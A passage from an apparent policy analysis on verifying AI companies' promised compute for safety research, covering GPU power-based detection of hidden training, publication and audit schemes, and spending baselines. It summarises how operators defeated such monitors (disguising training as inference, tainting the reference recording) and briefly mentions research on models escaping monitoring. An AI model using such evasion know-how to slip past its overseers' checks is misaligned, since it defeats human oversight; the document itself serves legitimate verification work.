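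They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The best disguise mixed small updates to the model with ordinary inference. When the software had not seen that disguise before, it caught 48 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. An extra rule that checked for a brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and treated anything different as suspicious. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the reference recording can make the monitor miss hidden training later. Adding 18 short samples of training to 340 of permitted work stopped the monitor from detecting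 one kind of hidden training, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Both experiments used a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) deals with whole data centres but tests its method on simulated data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that companies or governments could probably get around chip-based checks and external sensors until researchers have done much more work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

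Those standards are meant for rival states that might tamper with hardware. For rules within one country, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access inside companies could check how much compute goes to customers. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties are harsh enough.

### Why safety work is harder to recognise

None of these methods can show whether a training run is for safety. A team that trains a model to find hidden sabotage in code uses the same kinds of calculation as a team that trains it to be a better programmer, and the resulting model may be better at both. The projects differ in their purpose and in what the company does with the results, neither of which affects a chip's power use.

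Enforcing a compute floor also requires proof that chips were used for a particular purpose, whereas a verifier enforcing a ban on large training runs only has to show that most chips were used for something else. In the example with 10,000 chips, a verifier enforcing a 10 percent safety floor must confirm that 720,000 chip-hours a month went to safety research.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide compute between stages such as training, evaluation, experiments and internal use of AI. Their list has no separate category for safety work, which can occur at any of those stages. They suggest software that labels each job sent to a cluster, but someone has to define the labels. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify the figures a company reports.

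The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that companies will know far more about each project than a regulator does. Even if companies label their research honestly, safety work can still advance capabilities. In its projections, the group assumes that giving 25 percent of compute to safety research would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5 percent to capability research. Since its proposal leaves only 5 percent for capability research, this spillover would double the effective amount.

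### Publish the work

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the research they count towards the safety floor, which would avoid most arguments over what qualifies as safety research. A company that relabelled capability research as safety research would pay for all the compute and then have to share the results with its competitors.

Suppose an improvement costs $30 million in compute and would earn the company $100 million if rivals didn't have it, but only $20 million if they did. The company gains $70 million if it can call the work safety research and keep it secret, but loses $10 million if it has to publish, in which case it has no reason to call the project safety research.

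The floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to limit the harm from relabelling. By default, companies would publish the results and code of every job they ran on this compute. They could withhold code covered by exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal how a model is built.

Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would have full records of the work and would be told to make sure any capability progress became public. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research without too much capability research, the government would raise the floor.

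The AI Futures Project admits that this could make safety research less useful. A company might keep its newest code and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, so researchers would study systems unlike the ones that matter most. Exceptions reduce this problem, but the company could use each one to hide capability research.

Publication also works less well if it comes late. A company that uses an improvement for three months before its rivals see it may already have earned back the cost, especially during a fast takeoff, so the rule needs a short deadline. If a company relabels capabilities work as safety work anyway, publication spreads the capability gains to everyone, including developers in other countries, which is another reason to start with a low floor.

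Publication does little to prevent substitution. A company that already gives 8 percent of its compute to safety could cut that to 5 percent, publish all of it and still meet the floor.

### Or let auditors judge it

Under another approach, which the AI Futures Project considers competitive with publication, companies could keep their safety research private while outside auditors checked that it really was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each company would gain by using any capability insights from that research in its best models, and the government would adjust the floor based on those estimates.

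Researchers could then work with the company's newest models and code without revealing its secrets. But the auditors would have to make the distinction that publication is meant to avoid, and predict the value of improvements the company had not yet made. The company would know more than the auditors and would have a reason to understate the gains. Classification is difficult even without such pressure. The two people who scored companies' White House commitments for Wang and colleagues disagreed on 24 percent of yes-or-no questions.

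Publication is the better default because it lets any researcher look for other work relabelled as safety research, whereas a company has to persuade only a few auditors. Auditors are more useful for research that would be dangerous to publish, such as ways for a model to escape monitoring. A regulator could let companies meet up to a fifth of the floor with private research that auditors had classified as safety work, so that an auditing mistake would affect only a small part of the total.

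### Following the money

Audited accounts can show that a foundation paid a grant and that the recipient spent it. They seldom show whether a company does more safety work as a result, because company accounts don't usually list safety separately. Gan could use Anthropic's accounts to calculate an upper limit on the share of compute used by paying customers, but could not calculate the share used for safety.

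The recipient of a restricted grant must spend it on a named purpose and can be required to report on the spending. But the restriction covers only the grant. A charity that receives $4 million for testing AI models can spend it all on testing and move $4 million of its own money from testing to something else.

To detect that, a funder needs a *baseline*, the amount the recipient must keep spending from its own budget. In the earlier example, the baseline is $300 million. The company's total of $350 million is only $50 million above it, so the funder could withhold or reclaim the other $150 million.

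The funder should calculate the baseline from years before anyone announced the reserve, or the company could cut its safety budget first to lower the baseline. For a growing company, the baseline should be a share of spending. If a company spends $300 million of its $6 billion budget on safety and then doubles its budget, a fixed baseline would let safety's share fall from 5 to 2.5 percent. The company must also use the same definition of safety throughout, because it could otherwise hide a cut by relabelling other work as safety.

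Even a good baseline cannot show what the company would have done without the reserve. A company that had planned to double its safety budget to $600 million, but kept it at $300 million because outside money was coming, would still pass the test.

### What can be checked now

| Promise | What outsiders can check today | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $500 million to independent safety groups this year | Payments, from audited accounts and the recipients | That other donors don't give less |
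| Keep the ordinary safety budget above a baseline | Spending, if auditors can see a separate safety budget | The labels, and what the company would otherwise have spent |
| Give outside researchers 10,000 chips for a year | Chip-hours, which the researchers can count themselves | That the company doesn't cut its own safety work |
| Give 10 percent of all compute to safety research | Little without access to internal records; with access, the total and how the company labels it | That the work is mainly about safety |

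The strongest promise a company can make about compute is to donate it, because the recipients know whether they received it and the company cannot keep the promise by relabelling its own research. The AI Futures Project would let companies count compute donated to safety nonprofits towards their floor. But outside researchers may not have access to a company's unreleased models, and some of the most important safety work has to happen inside the company. For that work, whether the company has met a promised percentage still depends largely on what it labels as safety.
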